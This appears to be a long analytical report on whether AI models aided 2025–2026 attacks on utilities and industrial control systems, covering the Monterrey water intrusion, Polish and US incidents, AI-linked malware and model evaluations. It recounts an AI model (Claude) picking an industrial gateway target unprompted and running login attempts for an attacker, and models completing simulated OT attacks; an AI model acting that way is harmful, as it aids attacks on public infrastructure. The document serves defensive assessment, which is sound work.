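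Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, and it concludes from the case that utilities need more of it. Even so, it says that it has not observed AI carrying out attacks on industrial systems by itself, and that public discussion has amplified fear and hype. Its advertising for the full report is less careful, calling the case "the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment" and saying that an AI "autonomously" targeted industrial control systems. Its analysts found a failed attempt to log in to a server on the office side. A reader who saw only the advertisement would probably think the attacker had got much further.

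Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Gambit Security doesn't believe a foreign government was involved, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks, though the attacker consistently used Spanish. It is also unclear how many people took part. Gambit wrote in February of "a small group of individuals", while SOCRadar's summary of the April report describes a single operator. The most striking claim about the campaign is that AI let one person do the work of a team, but if several people took part, AI did less.

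Gambit could study this attacker only because they left their records exposed. More careful attackers may use AI in ways nobody has seen, and they may be better or worse at it. A single case can show that a use of AI is possible, but not how common it is.

### Old techniques, and a target the attacker had not asked for

Dragos concludes that the attack contained no new technique and no new capability against industrial equipment. It also concludes that AI led an attacker with no known interest in OT to a utility's control systems, or at least to the server in front of them. The five tests help show how these seemingly conflicting conclusions can both be right.

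The attack was not new by the *method* test. Gambit counts 20 exploits for 20 flaws, all listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Finding a known flaw in a victim's system is a routine part of hacking, though SC Media's wording, that Claude "identified" the flaws, could suggest that it discovered them. At the water utility, the attacker tried to exploit weak passwords and failed. This was also not the first break-in where an AI did much of the work. Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them.

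The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility had no physical effect. No pump stopped and no customer lost water. In that respect it was less serious than the Muleshoe attack, which made a water tank overflow.

The campaign reached nine to twelve public bodies in about seven weeks, a large scale for one person, if one person was responsible. But only one of those bodies was a utility. Sandworm and Volt Typhoon each reached several utilities, with no reported help from AI.

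The campaign may have reached more utilities later. In September 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described related activity that affected a Mexican transport organisation, federal ministries, and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. It observed one intrusion in April and found the attackers' servers still in use in June. Unit 42 doesn't name the water utilities, so one could be Monterrey's, and it reports no effect on control systems. Its evidence of AI use is less direct than Gambit's. The attackers ran a chat interface for language models on one of their servers, which is fairly good evidence. They also wrote a series of numbered scripts, each correcting the last, but people without AI do that too. *Operation Escaneo Targets Latin American Critical Infrastructure*, a summary by the news aggregator ThreatCluster, attributes the later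 activity to a group called MexicanMafia. That attribution is a lead at most, and it doesn't identify the person who was in Monterrey's network in January.

The *attacker* test is harder. Dragos argues that far more attackers know how to break into office networks than know anything about industrial equipment. If AI points some of the larger group towards control systems, utilities will face attackers who would not have targeted them before. WaterISAC agrees and expects more attackers, but adds that AI-enabled attacks are "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated". Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, went further, telling Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge".

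The Monterrey case doesn't support as strong a statement as Ben Am's. Claude supplied enough knowledge to recognise an industrial gateway and see why it might matter. It didn't have to supply the knowledge needed to run a water system, because the attacker never got that far. Dragos' view that the attacker knew little about operational technology (OT) is plausible, since the attacker showed no such knowledge and, according to SOCRadar, asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems elsewhere in the campaign. But the attacker knew they were inside a water utility, and might have noticed a server for controlling equipment without help, perhaps some days later. The test is inconclusive because the attacker's skills are mostly unknown.

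The Monterrey intrusion comes closest to meeting the *direction* criterion. Claude chose a target that its user had not mentioned and gave a reason, whereas Stuxnet's developers chose its target themselves.

The attacker had, however, been asking Claude for suggestions of this kind. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Claims Journal that the attacker kept asking Claude where else to find government identities and which other systems to search. After weeks of such questions, a model told to survey a network is likely to rank whatever it finds. So "unprompted" is accurate for Claude's choice of the industrial target, but the attacker had prompted it to suggest targets in general.

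It's less clear who decided to act on the suggestion. SecurityWeek writes both that Claude recommended the login attempts and that it directed them. According to SOCRadar, the attacker had approved certain kinds of command before the campaign began, so Claude may not have needed permission for every step. But Claude ran only about five commands per prompt, so a person was seldom away from the keyboard for long and could have stopped it. On this evidence, Claude selected the target and did the work under a person's loose supervision. That passes the test of direction only in a limited way, and it falls well short of an agent operating equipment on its own initiative.

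Dragos' two conclusions are compatible because the techniques were old, but the idea of using them on the gateway came from the model. How much the suggestion matters depends partly on who receives it. This attacker wanted personal data and gave up on the gateway after two failed rounds. An extortionist would have had more reason to keep trying, because losing control of its pumps puts a utility under more pressure to pay than losing a list of suppliers' bids.

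## Was AI used in the largest recent attacks on utilities?

Four cases since the end of 2025 stand out: an attack on Polish energy sites, two campaigns against controllers in the United States, and the shutdown of a British power plant. Investigators reported signs of AI in the Polish case, but the AI-written code ran at a factory that the same attackers hit on the same day. Nobody has published evidence of AI use in the other three.

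The attackers may still have used AI. Gambit reported finding an attacker's conversations with a model at Monterrey, but no investigator has reported finding any in these attacks. Investigators are unlikely to be able to tell from damaged devices or network logs that an attacker asked a model for advice.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, one of the country's national response teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction. The farms kept generating power, but the grid companies could no longer control them remotely. The attackers might have had enough access to stop generation too, but according to CERT Polska, losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid.

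The attackers also tried to destroy data at a heat-and-power plant that serves almost half a million customers. Intruders had been active in its network as early as March. The destruction had already begun on more than 100 computers when security software stopped it. A third target, a manufacturing company, was unconnected to the energy sites, and CERT Polska thinks the attackers chose it opportunistically.

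CERT Polska recovered two data-destroying programs, DynoWiper and LazyWiper. It judges that a large language model probably wrote at least part of LazyWiper, which was used at the manufacturer. LazyWiper's file-overwriting function differs in style and layout from the rest of the script and contains nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. CERT Polska attributes only this function to a model in one passage, but most of the script in another.

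Style is fairly weak evidence that a model wrote the function, since people also paste in odd code they found elsewhere. If a model did write it, the model didn't help much. The function overwrites only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but CERT Polska found that this was much slower than overwriting the whole file.

The attackers used DynoWiper at the heat-and-power plant and on some operator screens at the renewable sites. CERT Polska's analysts examined it in the same report and did not suggest that AI had written it. They noted a typing mistake in a folder name and some resemblance to older Russian tools. That they didn't mention AI is some evidence against its use in writing DynoWiper, because they were clearly looking for signs of AI and were willing to report them.

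The attackers had automated at least part of the damage at the farms. They worked through the devices in numerical order, and when an attempt on one device failed, they left the rest of that group alone. An ordinary script would behave like this, whereas an AI agent would probably have tried the next device.

An attack on a second heat-and-power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, became known later. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the equipment that treats the plant's process water. Operators restarted the plant quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Contractors were working there that day, and staff at first assumed one of them had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the others, and working out what had happened took more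 than three months.

The attackers had reached this plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its sites. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. That makes it the best candidate for a new method in the four cases, although entering one organisation through its connection with another is an old idea. CERT Polska doesn't mention AI when describing the route.

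The attackers studied this plant's network for only about a week. Sandworm had spent many months preparing the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, but stopping a controller requires less understanding than operating a grid. The preparation for the Polish attack also had gaps, and the attackers failed to connect to some of the equipment they targeted.

CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group called Static Tundra, because the attackers' servers and hijacked routers largely match that group's. The Hacker News (2026) reports that analysts link Static Tundra to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and that two security companies, Dragos and ESET, had named a different group with moderate confidence. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm took part. The LazyWiper script, which was probably written by AI, did not help identify the attackers because it had no distinctive features. AI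 may have helped these attackers most by hiding their coding habits.

### Iranian attacks on American controllers, from March 2026

The US government's clearest attribution to Iran concerns a campaign that began by March 2026. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued in April and updated on 22 July, the FBI, CISA and other agencies assess that a group of Iranian-affiliated hackers is trying to cause disruption inside the United States. They give no level of confidence and name no victims. The targets included local governments, water systems and energy companies.

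The hackers altered the programs in controllers and falsified the readings on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being warned. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss, but the agencies describe no accident or injury. Both kinds of tampering have precedents. Stuxnet showed operators false readings, and TRISIS interfered with a safety system.

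The agencies don't mention AI. They say the hackers connected to badly configured controllers over the internet and used the manufacturers' own programming software. The attacks involved no new vulnerability. Engineers use the same software for ordinary maintenance, and it already does much of what an attacker might otherwise ask an AI model to do.

The agencies' silence about AI is also some evidence that the attackers didn't use it, though weaker evidence than CERT Polska's silence, because the agencies published much less of their analysis. They had been in contact with victims for several months before the July update. In August the NSA, one of these agencies, joined others in warning about AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers, so it was willing to raise the subject.

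Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber analyst, said that warning appeared to describe a continuation of the suspected Iranian activity, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026). If Kaiser is right, the same hackers may have started using AI by August in a campaign that had been disrupting controllers since March.

### The attacks on US water systems in July 2026

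In late July, water utilities across the United States began losing control of their equipment. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice dated 30 July, reports that attackers reached controllers exposed to the internet and locked operators out by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. At least one organisation also found altered programs at several sites.

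Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so some towns told residents to boil their water. The effect on each utility depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could take over by hand. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) reports no evidence that the attacks had any dangerous effect on the water supply.

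The known number of victims kept rising for months. The FBI and EPA had reports from at least seven states by 30 July, and in early August CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* raised that count to at least 12, citing unnamed sources. NPR reported in August that Minnesota officials had counted more than 30 affected systems in their state. In late August CISA gave the first federal count of victims, saying that more than 100 water and wastewater systems had been targeted in July, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026). By 9 December NPR was reporting that the victims included hundreds of American water facilities and thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries.

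These figures don't show a single attack growing, because the last one includes a second wave in July that used different software against a different type of controller. Dragos made that wave public only in December. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* refers to water systems in its headline but to exposed controllers in its summary, and one system can have several controllers. "Targeted" may also include systems that the attackers failed to disrupt. Most of the increase probably reflects better information about what happened in July.

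Attribution is weaker than for the spring campaign. NPR reported in December that the federal government had still not accused any group or country, though most experts thought Iran was the most likely culprit. The Next Web, citing CNBC, reported in August that CISA, the FBI and the EPA had blamed Iran, but the July notice does not name an attacker. CNBC may have been referring to the April advisory. In *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Musheno (2026) attributes the attacks to Iran and says they took months to prepare.

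Dragos is more cautious and doesn't attribute the second wave to any state. In November it examined files that a self-described hacktivist group, the American Reckoning, had released about the July attacks, and judged them genuine. It found technical overlap between the hackers behind the second wave and Cyber Av3ngers, the group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but no clear connection.

The FBI and EPA's notice doesn't mention AI. This omission is weaker evidence against AI use than the others, because the agencies wrote the notice as practical advice within days of the first reports, and because changing a password leaves investigators little code to examine. But NPR's account of Dragos' research, more than four months later, also reports no evidence of AI use. It mentions AI only as making attacks easier in general.

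The idea that AI was linked to the water attacks spread in August partly because people confused two stories. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, an Axios article, Sabin (2026) wrote that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. Programmable logic controllers in general did play that role, but the script was for Siemens controllers, and at that point the FBI had seen the July lockouts only on Rockwell Automation controllers. The script may have played a part in other attacks that summer, but it doesn't show how the Minnesota utilities lost control.

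### The British power plant

On 22 August the Telegraph reported that hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The government confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a small generator. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, said nobody had lost power and called the generator "tiny", according to Envirotec's *Iran linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026).

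Press reports describe a gas-fired British plant of about 15 megawatts, according to *Energy Disruption in UK Critical Infrastructure and the Growing OT Cyber Threat* by LevelBlue, a company that sells security services. The 2016 attack near Kyiv cut off more than thirteen times as much power. The British plant seems to be a "peaker", which runs only when demand is high or the wind drops. Many peakers run for a few hours a week, so the grid may have lost very little electricity during the four-day shutdown. The Telegraph nevertheless believes this was the first time a hacker had shut down a British power plant.

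Officials have not named the plant, and nobody has published how the attackers got in, which equipment they reached or what software they used. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* infers from the month's delay that the authorities wanted to keep the attack quiet. The delay may instead be due to the plant's size, since a government source told the Telegraph that it was well below the size at which operators must report cyber incidents. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) notes that the National Cyber Security Centre is understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power stations, which the plant's size would also explain.

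The British government has not formally blamed Iran or anyone else. Iran had a motive, because Britain was letting American aircraft fly what it called defensive operations from British bases. The Revolutionary Guards had declared in July that any base used against Iran was a legitimate target. But LevelBlue points out that no official technical report supports the attribution to Iran.

Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Axios he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the British and American attacks. He also said the type of plant and the devices the hackers had accessed were unknown. Without those details, his judgement probably rests on timing and the choice of target, unless he has information he hasn't shared.

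There is no public evidence that AI was or wasn't used in this case. The Next Web's article ends with several examples of AI-assisted hacking, but none involves the power plant.

### Do so many victims mean that AI helped?

The number of utilities hit within days does not by itself show that the attackers needed AI. Cyber Av3ngers compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers in 2023, according to the FBI, CISA and the other agencies, with no reported help from AI. CISA's figure of more than 100 water systems for the recent attacks is not much larger. The later figure of hundreds of facilities is a clear increase, although the 2023 total counts devices rather than facilities.

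The number of victims is also a poor measure of the work involved. Once attackers can lock one controller of a particular model, a simple script can repeat the attack on every other one it can reach. The FBI and EPA noticed similarities in how outside contractors had set up several victims' networks, and warned that this could multiply an attacker's successes. AI might have shortened the work on the first controller, but it would have added little to repeating the attack on others.

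A better sign of AI would be an attacker who quickly made changes suited to each of many dissimilar plants. The spring campaign came somewhat closer to this than the July lockouts did. Its hackers targeted controllers from Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens, whereas the 2023 campaign targeted only one manufacturer's. At one site, the spring hackers kept the normal program running while overriding its safety limits. An AI model could have helped them learn the unfamiliar equipment, but they also had each manufacturer's software, and Iranian hackers had been studying such controllers for years.

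War explains the timing better. The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and hackers were disrupting American controllers by March. The agencies think the escalation was probably a response to the fighting. The 2023 campaign also began during a war, a few weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, and its hackers left messages against Israeli equipment. But the agencies list internet addresses that the hackers behind the 2026 attacks were already using in January 2025, so the war may have led them to use access and knowledge they had been building up.

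A government at war also has reason to value small disruptions. Locking a small town out of its pumps does little military damage to the United States, but it gets news coverage. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Axios that utilities attract state hackers because even minor trouble is highly visible.

The attackers could reach so many places because the devices were exposed. CISA found that attackers often got in through controllers connected directly to cellular modems, Slashdot reports. Experts cited in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* say many public water systems lack defences against hackers. Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR that disrupting industrial equipment at scale now depends on "exposure, not skill". Dragos sells protection for such equipment, but the claim doesn't favour AI as an explanation. If attackers no longer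 need much skill, AI helps them less, because skill is mainly what it supplies.

Exposed devices and the war together account for most of what happened. Exposure alone can't explain it, because utilities had left devices open for years before 2026. The Polish attacks fit a similar pattern. A state-linked group with a grievance found default passwords and poorly protected remote access at dozens of similar sites.

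AI may still have played a part. Models improved quickly during the same months in which the war began, so the timing alone can't separate their effects. The July attacks meet one condition of the scale test, because they reached more utilities than the 2023 campaign, but they don't meet the other, which requires evidence that AI accounted for the increase. Recovered prompts or an AI company's confirmation that it had banned the attackers' accounts would provide that evidence. If attacks continued at this rate in peacetime, that would also suggest AI played a part, because the war could no longer explain them.

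## Does control-system code written with AI work?

In 2026, security companies and government agencies described three sets of tools for attacking industrial equipment that at least one source has linked to AI. ZionSiphon, malware that refers to Israeli water plants, could not have worked. The scripts behind the August warning about Siemens controllers let attackers read and change data on real equipment, though the agencies report no damage. TURNTAG altered settings on working machines in several countries, but the claim that AI helped write it is second-hand.

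Code can work in several senses. It may run on an office computer without reaching a pump, or reach the pump's controller without changing anything important. It may also disrupt a plant in a way its author did not intend. Under Wylie's definition, industrial malware must be able to do some harm in a control network, but the harm need not be what its author wanted.

### ZionSiphon

On 16 April 2026, Darktrace, a British network security vendor, published an analysis describing ZionSiphon as malware for sabotaging Israeli desalination plants. The code names real plants and Israel's national water company, and contains instructions meant to raise the chlorine dose. Press reports pointed out that an error stopped the program from running, but that a minor correction would fix it.

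Dragos had examined the same program for its customers in March and was much less alarmed. In *ZionSiphon*, Dragos' blog post replying to Darktrace, Jimmy Wylie calls the program "a poor attempt at generating OT malware using an LLM" (large language model). He accepts that a small correction would let it run, but says it would then hit one fault after another. ZionSiphon checks whether it is in a desalination plant by searching the infected computer for certain software, but the software names are fictional, as are the names of the files it is supposed to use to change the chlorine dose. Wylie thinks a model probably guessed both sets of names. He also found mistakes in code that any malware might have, such as the code for spreading on USB sticks and deleting itself.

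Wylie estimates that a working version of ZionSiphon would take months more. The attackers would have to study desalination and the particular plant, and would probably have to break into its network to collect what they needed. Assante and Lee put this work in the second stage of an attack, and whoever made ZionSiphon seems to have skipped it.

A third analysis, *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), comes from DomainTools, a company that sells data about internet domains. DomainTools agrees that ZionSiphon cannot affect a plant. The program's location check fails even on machines in Israel, and the program often deletes itself as a result. DomainTools also found no code that could have commanded a controller. But it rates the malware's author more highly than Dragos does. It calls the design "conceptually mature" and sees a structured understanding of water treatment in the program's vocabulary.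 It also considers the ordinary Windows part of the malware fully functional, although that part behaved differently between test runs.

Much of this disagreement is about the industrial file names, which DomainTools reads as a sign that the author knew such plants and Dragos reads as a sign of the opposite. Dragos has the better argument, because a file name helps an attacker only if a computer at the plant has a file with that name, and language models are good at producing names that merely sound right. The plants' own names are real, but anyone can look those up.

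ZionSiphon's code is broken, but it may still have served its author's purpose. It contains a message about poisoning the people of Tel Aviv and Haifa, which has no technical function. DomainTools suggests that the author may have wanted people to find the program and be frightened by it. DomainTools considers an Iranian origin plausible but unproven, because somebody else could have added the message to implicate Iran. Wylie complains that defenders who spend time on ZionSiphon have less time for VOLTZITE, Dragos' name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon. That is a fair point about priorities, though his post also promotes a Dragos report that covers the group.

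This failure may not reflect what current AI can do. ZionSiphon has been in circulation since 2025, so any model that helped write it dates from that year or earlier, and later models may do better. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports tests in which Claude helped develop strategies for attacking controllers that water utilities use. Wylie offers some broader evidence. He says Dragos analysts regularly find attack tools for industrial equipment in malware collections, including attempts made with language models, and that many of these tools don't work. But he gives no numbers. Those collections also hold unfinished testing tools, and a capable attacker would try to keep a working tool out of them.

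### The August warning about Siemens controllers

The scripts that US agencies described on 19 August got further. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from the NSA, CISA, FBI, Department of Energy (DOE) and EPA, reports that attackers were searching the internet for badly protected Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers then used AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to read data from controllers and write data to them. The most heavily targeted sectors included energy, water, manufacturing, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

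The agencies think the attackers were probably learning about the sites and refining their tools against particular controller models so that they could cause disruption later. The agencies call this an active threat rather than a theoretical one, but they describe no disruption caused by the scripts. They also don't say who the attackers were or how many controllers the attackers reached.

The scripts therefore worked in the sense that they reached real equipment and could change data on it. This does not show that the attackers could have used that access to cause the effect they wanted. They may have been holding back, or may not have known what to change.

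AI probably contributed less than the phrase "AI-generated" suggests. The attackers relied on known flaws, weak or default passwords and public information about the controllers. They also built their scripts on free software that engineers use for legitimate automation, so the model didn't have to work out how to communicate with a controller. An experienced programmer could have done the same job, though more slowly. The agencies' claim that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time required is plausible, but they don't measure the reduction or compare these attackers with earlier ones.

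The agencies' phrase "an evolution in threat actor capabilities" describes attackers getting better at something they could already do. Some of the press coverage was less restrained. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* refers in its headline to attacks on "an unprecedented scale", although the agencies give no figure for the scale. Infosecurity Magazine inferred in *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) that the activity is likely linked to the summer's attacks on American water systems. Benny Czarny, who runs the security vendor OPSWAT, told the magazine that AI makes such scripts much easier to write and change, but he thought the main lesson was still to deny attackers a path to critical systems. His company sells products for this purpose, but the agencies also put basic protection first, advising utilities to find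 their controllers, install security updates on them and disconnect them from the internet.

The agencies state as fact that the scripts were AI-generated but publish no evidence for it. They may have good evidence. The NSA collects foreign communications, so it could have learned how the attackers work from their messages or computers, and it would have every reason not to say so. One hint of such evidence is the agencies' report that the attackers used AI to revise their code rapidly, which would be hard to establish from one finished script. But the agencies may only have compared several versions of the same script, and people revise scripts without AI too. The five signatories also probably relied on the same intelligence, so their agreement doesn't amount to five independent findings. It is reasonable to believe them, but outsiders can't check the claim.

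### TURNTAG and the second July wave

TURNTAG had the clearest effect on working equipment. According to NPR's 9 December report on Dragos' research, a group that Dragos calls STRUVITE used this malware in July 2026, shortly after the first wave of attacks had locked operators out of their controllers. STRUVITE changed the machines' settings without locking anyone out, trying to turn off alarms and push equipment towards its limits. Operators could notice the changes only if they knew the earlier settings and happened to check.

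Companies in several countries, some of them outside the water sector, use the type of controller that STRUVITE targeted. NPR reported a total of thousands of devices, some of them in oil and gas or manufacturing, across more than two dozen countries. That total seems to cover both July waves, so it isn't clear how many devices STRUVITE reached with TURNTAG.

Dragos calls TURNTAG unsophisticated but counts it as the tenth type of malware for industrial control systems since Stuxnet, which means Dragos judged it capable of doing harm. Dragos and Unit 42 both count FrostyGoop, the malware behind the heating failure in Lviv, as the ninth. The one difference Dragos sees from earlier samples is that attackers could use TURNTAG to send commands to a machine directly over the internet, without first breaking into a network or stealing a password. But Unit 42 notes that FrostyGoop could also work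 from outside if the internet could reach the device. TURNTAG may therefore differ less in what it can do than in how many exposed devices STRUVITE used it on.

Dragos says STRUVITE was trying to cause widespread disruption, but it's uncertain whether the group succeeded. NPR reports that the attacks had effects in several countries, but doesn't say what happened at any particular site. The attacks also went largely unnoticed for months, which is odd for an attempt at widespread disruption. Other safeguards may have limited the effects of many of the changes, and staff may have mistaken the results for ordinary faults, as they did at first at the second Polish heat-and-power plant.

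Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR that the attackers were tampering with machines but had "little understanding of the processes behind them". Such an attacker may well change an unimportant limit, but may also disable a critical alarm. Dragos warns that changes to safety settings could lead to environmental accidents or explosions if a plant has no backup to alert its staff. Dragos has an interest in this warning because it sells monitoring that could reveal such changes, but the reasoning is sound.

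The evidence that AI helped write TURNTAG is poor. Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026), an item in an AI-drafted news digest, attributes this view to Dragos. The item relies on a Startup Fortune story that, according to the digest, gives no further detail. It doesn't name TURNTAG, although the date and description fit. It also calls the malware Iran-linked, whereas NPR reports that Dragos hasn't tied STRUVITE to any state. NPR's reporter exchanged emails with Pearson and described the malware at some length, but didn't mention that AI might have helped write it.

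Dragos may well hold the view that Monitum OT attributes to it. If so, and if Dragos is right, TURNTAG would be the clearest case so far of AI-assisted code changing how working plants ran. Even then, it wouldn't show that the attackers needed AI. Dragos thinks the malware is simple. People wrote the first nine types of malware on Dragos's list with no reported help from a model, and several of those were far more complicated.

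### How analysts decide that AI wrote something

When analysts don't have an attacker's conversations with a model, as they did at Monterrey, they have to look in the code for signs that a model helped write it. CERT Polska pointed to odd comments and a change of style in LazyWiper. In ZionSiphon, Dragos noticed invented names, and DomainTools noticed convincing industrial terms but shallow engineering. These are sensible signs to look for, because a language model produces text that resembles what it has learned and often supplies something plausible when it lacks a fact.

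Someone who has never seen the inside of a desalination plant has to guess what its files are called, with or without AI. Invented names are therefore evidence of AI only to the extent that they appear more often in AI-assisted code than in other code. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of amateurs who use AI put invented names in a program like ZionSiphon, and 30% of those who don't use it do the same. An analyst who initially thought it equally likely that AI was or wasn't used should, after finding invented names, put the chance of AI at two in three, which is a reason to suspect AI but far from proof. The real percentages are very hard to establish, because malware authors seldom explain how they worked.

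Most of these signs are also mistakes, so analysts are more likely to recognise AI-written code when it is bad. An attacker who checks the model's names against a real plant and deletes the odd comments removes most of the evidence. ZionSiphon is therefore a poor guide to the general quality of AI-written malware, because its faults are much of the reason to think AI wrote it. If a model did help with TURNTAG, the code may show little sign of it because the code worked.

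The sources also mean different things when they say that AI wrote something. Dragos states without qualification that ZionSiphon was an attempt to generate malware with a model, though it calls the individual names only "likely" guesses. DomainTools thinks that a person directed the work and may have used a model for names and structure, but calls the evidence "not determinative". The agencies call the Siemens scripts "AI-generated" but also write of "AI-assisted" development, which could mean anything from one corrected line to a complete program. As attackers come to use AI every day, as many legitimate programmers already do, analysts will learn less about an attacker from finding some AI-written code in malware.

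Even proof that AI wrote a script would not settle the *attacker* test, because a novice who could never have written it alone and an expert who wanted to save time might produce nearly the same file.

### When simple code is enough

The tools differed in how much they had to get right about the target.

| Tool | What its makers had to know | Furthest known result | Evidence that AI helped |
|---|---|---|---|
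| ZionSiphon | The software and process at particular plants | None | Invented names and shallow engineering |
| Scripts for Siemens controllers | One maker's controllers | Read and changed data on real controllers | The agencies' statement, without published evidence |
| TURNTAG | One type of controller | Changed settings on working machines | A second-hand report |

ZionSiphon could have worked only if its author had known details of plants they had probably never seen. STRUVITE needed to know about one type of controller, and once it could change the settings on one exposed machine, it could do much the same to others. It apparently accepted whatever happened next. An attacker can be wrong about almost everything in a plant with this kind of exposed machine and still change something, so a model's general knowledge may be enough.

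An exposed controller also lets attackers see whether their code worked and try again. This helps them because code from an AI model often fails at first, as Claude's did at Monterrey. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA report that the attackers were testing and refining their methods against particular models of Siemens controller. ZionSiphon's operators could not have done this, because it had no link back to them to show what had gone wrong. Where utilities leave controllers open to the internet, attackers can do some of their testing on the victims' equipment instead of buying their own.

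The pattern is tentative because there are only three cases, and AI's part in each is in doubt. The people who wrote the code may also have differed in skill, and ZionSiphon is at least several months older than the other two. But the pattern doesn't depend on AI, because earlier attackers also found exposed equipment much easier to disrupt than a chosen plant or grid. If AI helped with the Siemens scripts and TURNTAG, it helped with the kind of attack that was already easy. No AI-written code in the three cases is known to have done what its author planned at a particular plant.

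## What can current AI models do against industrial systems in tests?

Researchers who run a test know which model they used, what help it had and how often it failed, whereas analysts who find malware usually have to guess whether a model helped write it. Across four tests of attacks on industrial systems from 2025 and 2026, the best models wrote attack plans that the testers accepted, completed a simulated control-system attack in some attempts and, with an expert's help, ran code on a real controller. None of the published results shows a model producing a chosen physical effect at a plant with working defences.

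### Writing a plan

The largest test covered only planning. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to put together the steps to achieve a given objective.

Three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Another three, which Frenos considered at the frontier of AI capabilities, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. Sabin gives no results for the remaining two.

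If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made about 250, so luck can't explain gaps this large. The gaps are still hard to interpret because Frenos has not named the models. For instance, an open-weight model oddly beat three that the testers considered frontier models. Some models may have refused part of the work, and Frenos may have counted refusals as failures, but Sabin doesn't mention refusals. Sabin also doesn't explain how Frenos judged the plans or say whether anyone checked that a successful plan would have worked.

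Planning is also only a small part of an attack. Frenos gave the models at least some of the information that a real attacker has to collect. Collecting it took Sandworm many months in Ukraine. Because nobody carried out the plans, a plan could succeed in the test even if its first step would have failed at a real plant.

Frenos sells simulated break-in tests for industrial networks, according to *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*, a press release on CIO Influence, so it benefits if utilities worry about attack planning. But its co-founder, Harry Thomas, made a reasonable point when he told reporters that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools might have raised the scores. The 90% figure may understate the models' planning ability, though it is a poor measure of whether they can carry out an attack.

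### Completing a simulated attack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has gone further and had models carry out attacks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build with a series of weaknesses to exploit. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology (OT). Another, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. In both, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network.

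In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the office range, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the sections of Cooling Tower that simulate ordinary IT. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it never reached the industrial stage. Its failure is therefore not evidence that it would have struggled with industrial equipment.

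AISI then received a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed the office range in 6 of 10.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI doesn't say how many attempts the April version made at Cooling Tower. If it also made ten, a model with a 30% chance of success would fail all of them only about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Even a low success rate might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, though at a real utility each failure could alert the staff.

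It is harder to tell what the success means for attacking a plant, because AISI's two posts don't describe the simulated equipment, what a completed attack does to it, or how much of the difficulty lies in the industrial part of the range. Once a model has got through the IT sections, it may need to understand a physical process well, or it may need to do little more than find the controller and send it a command.

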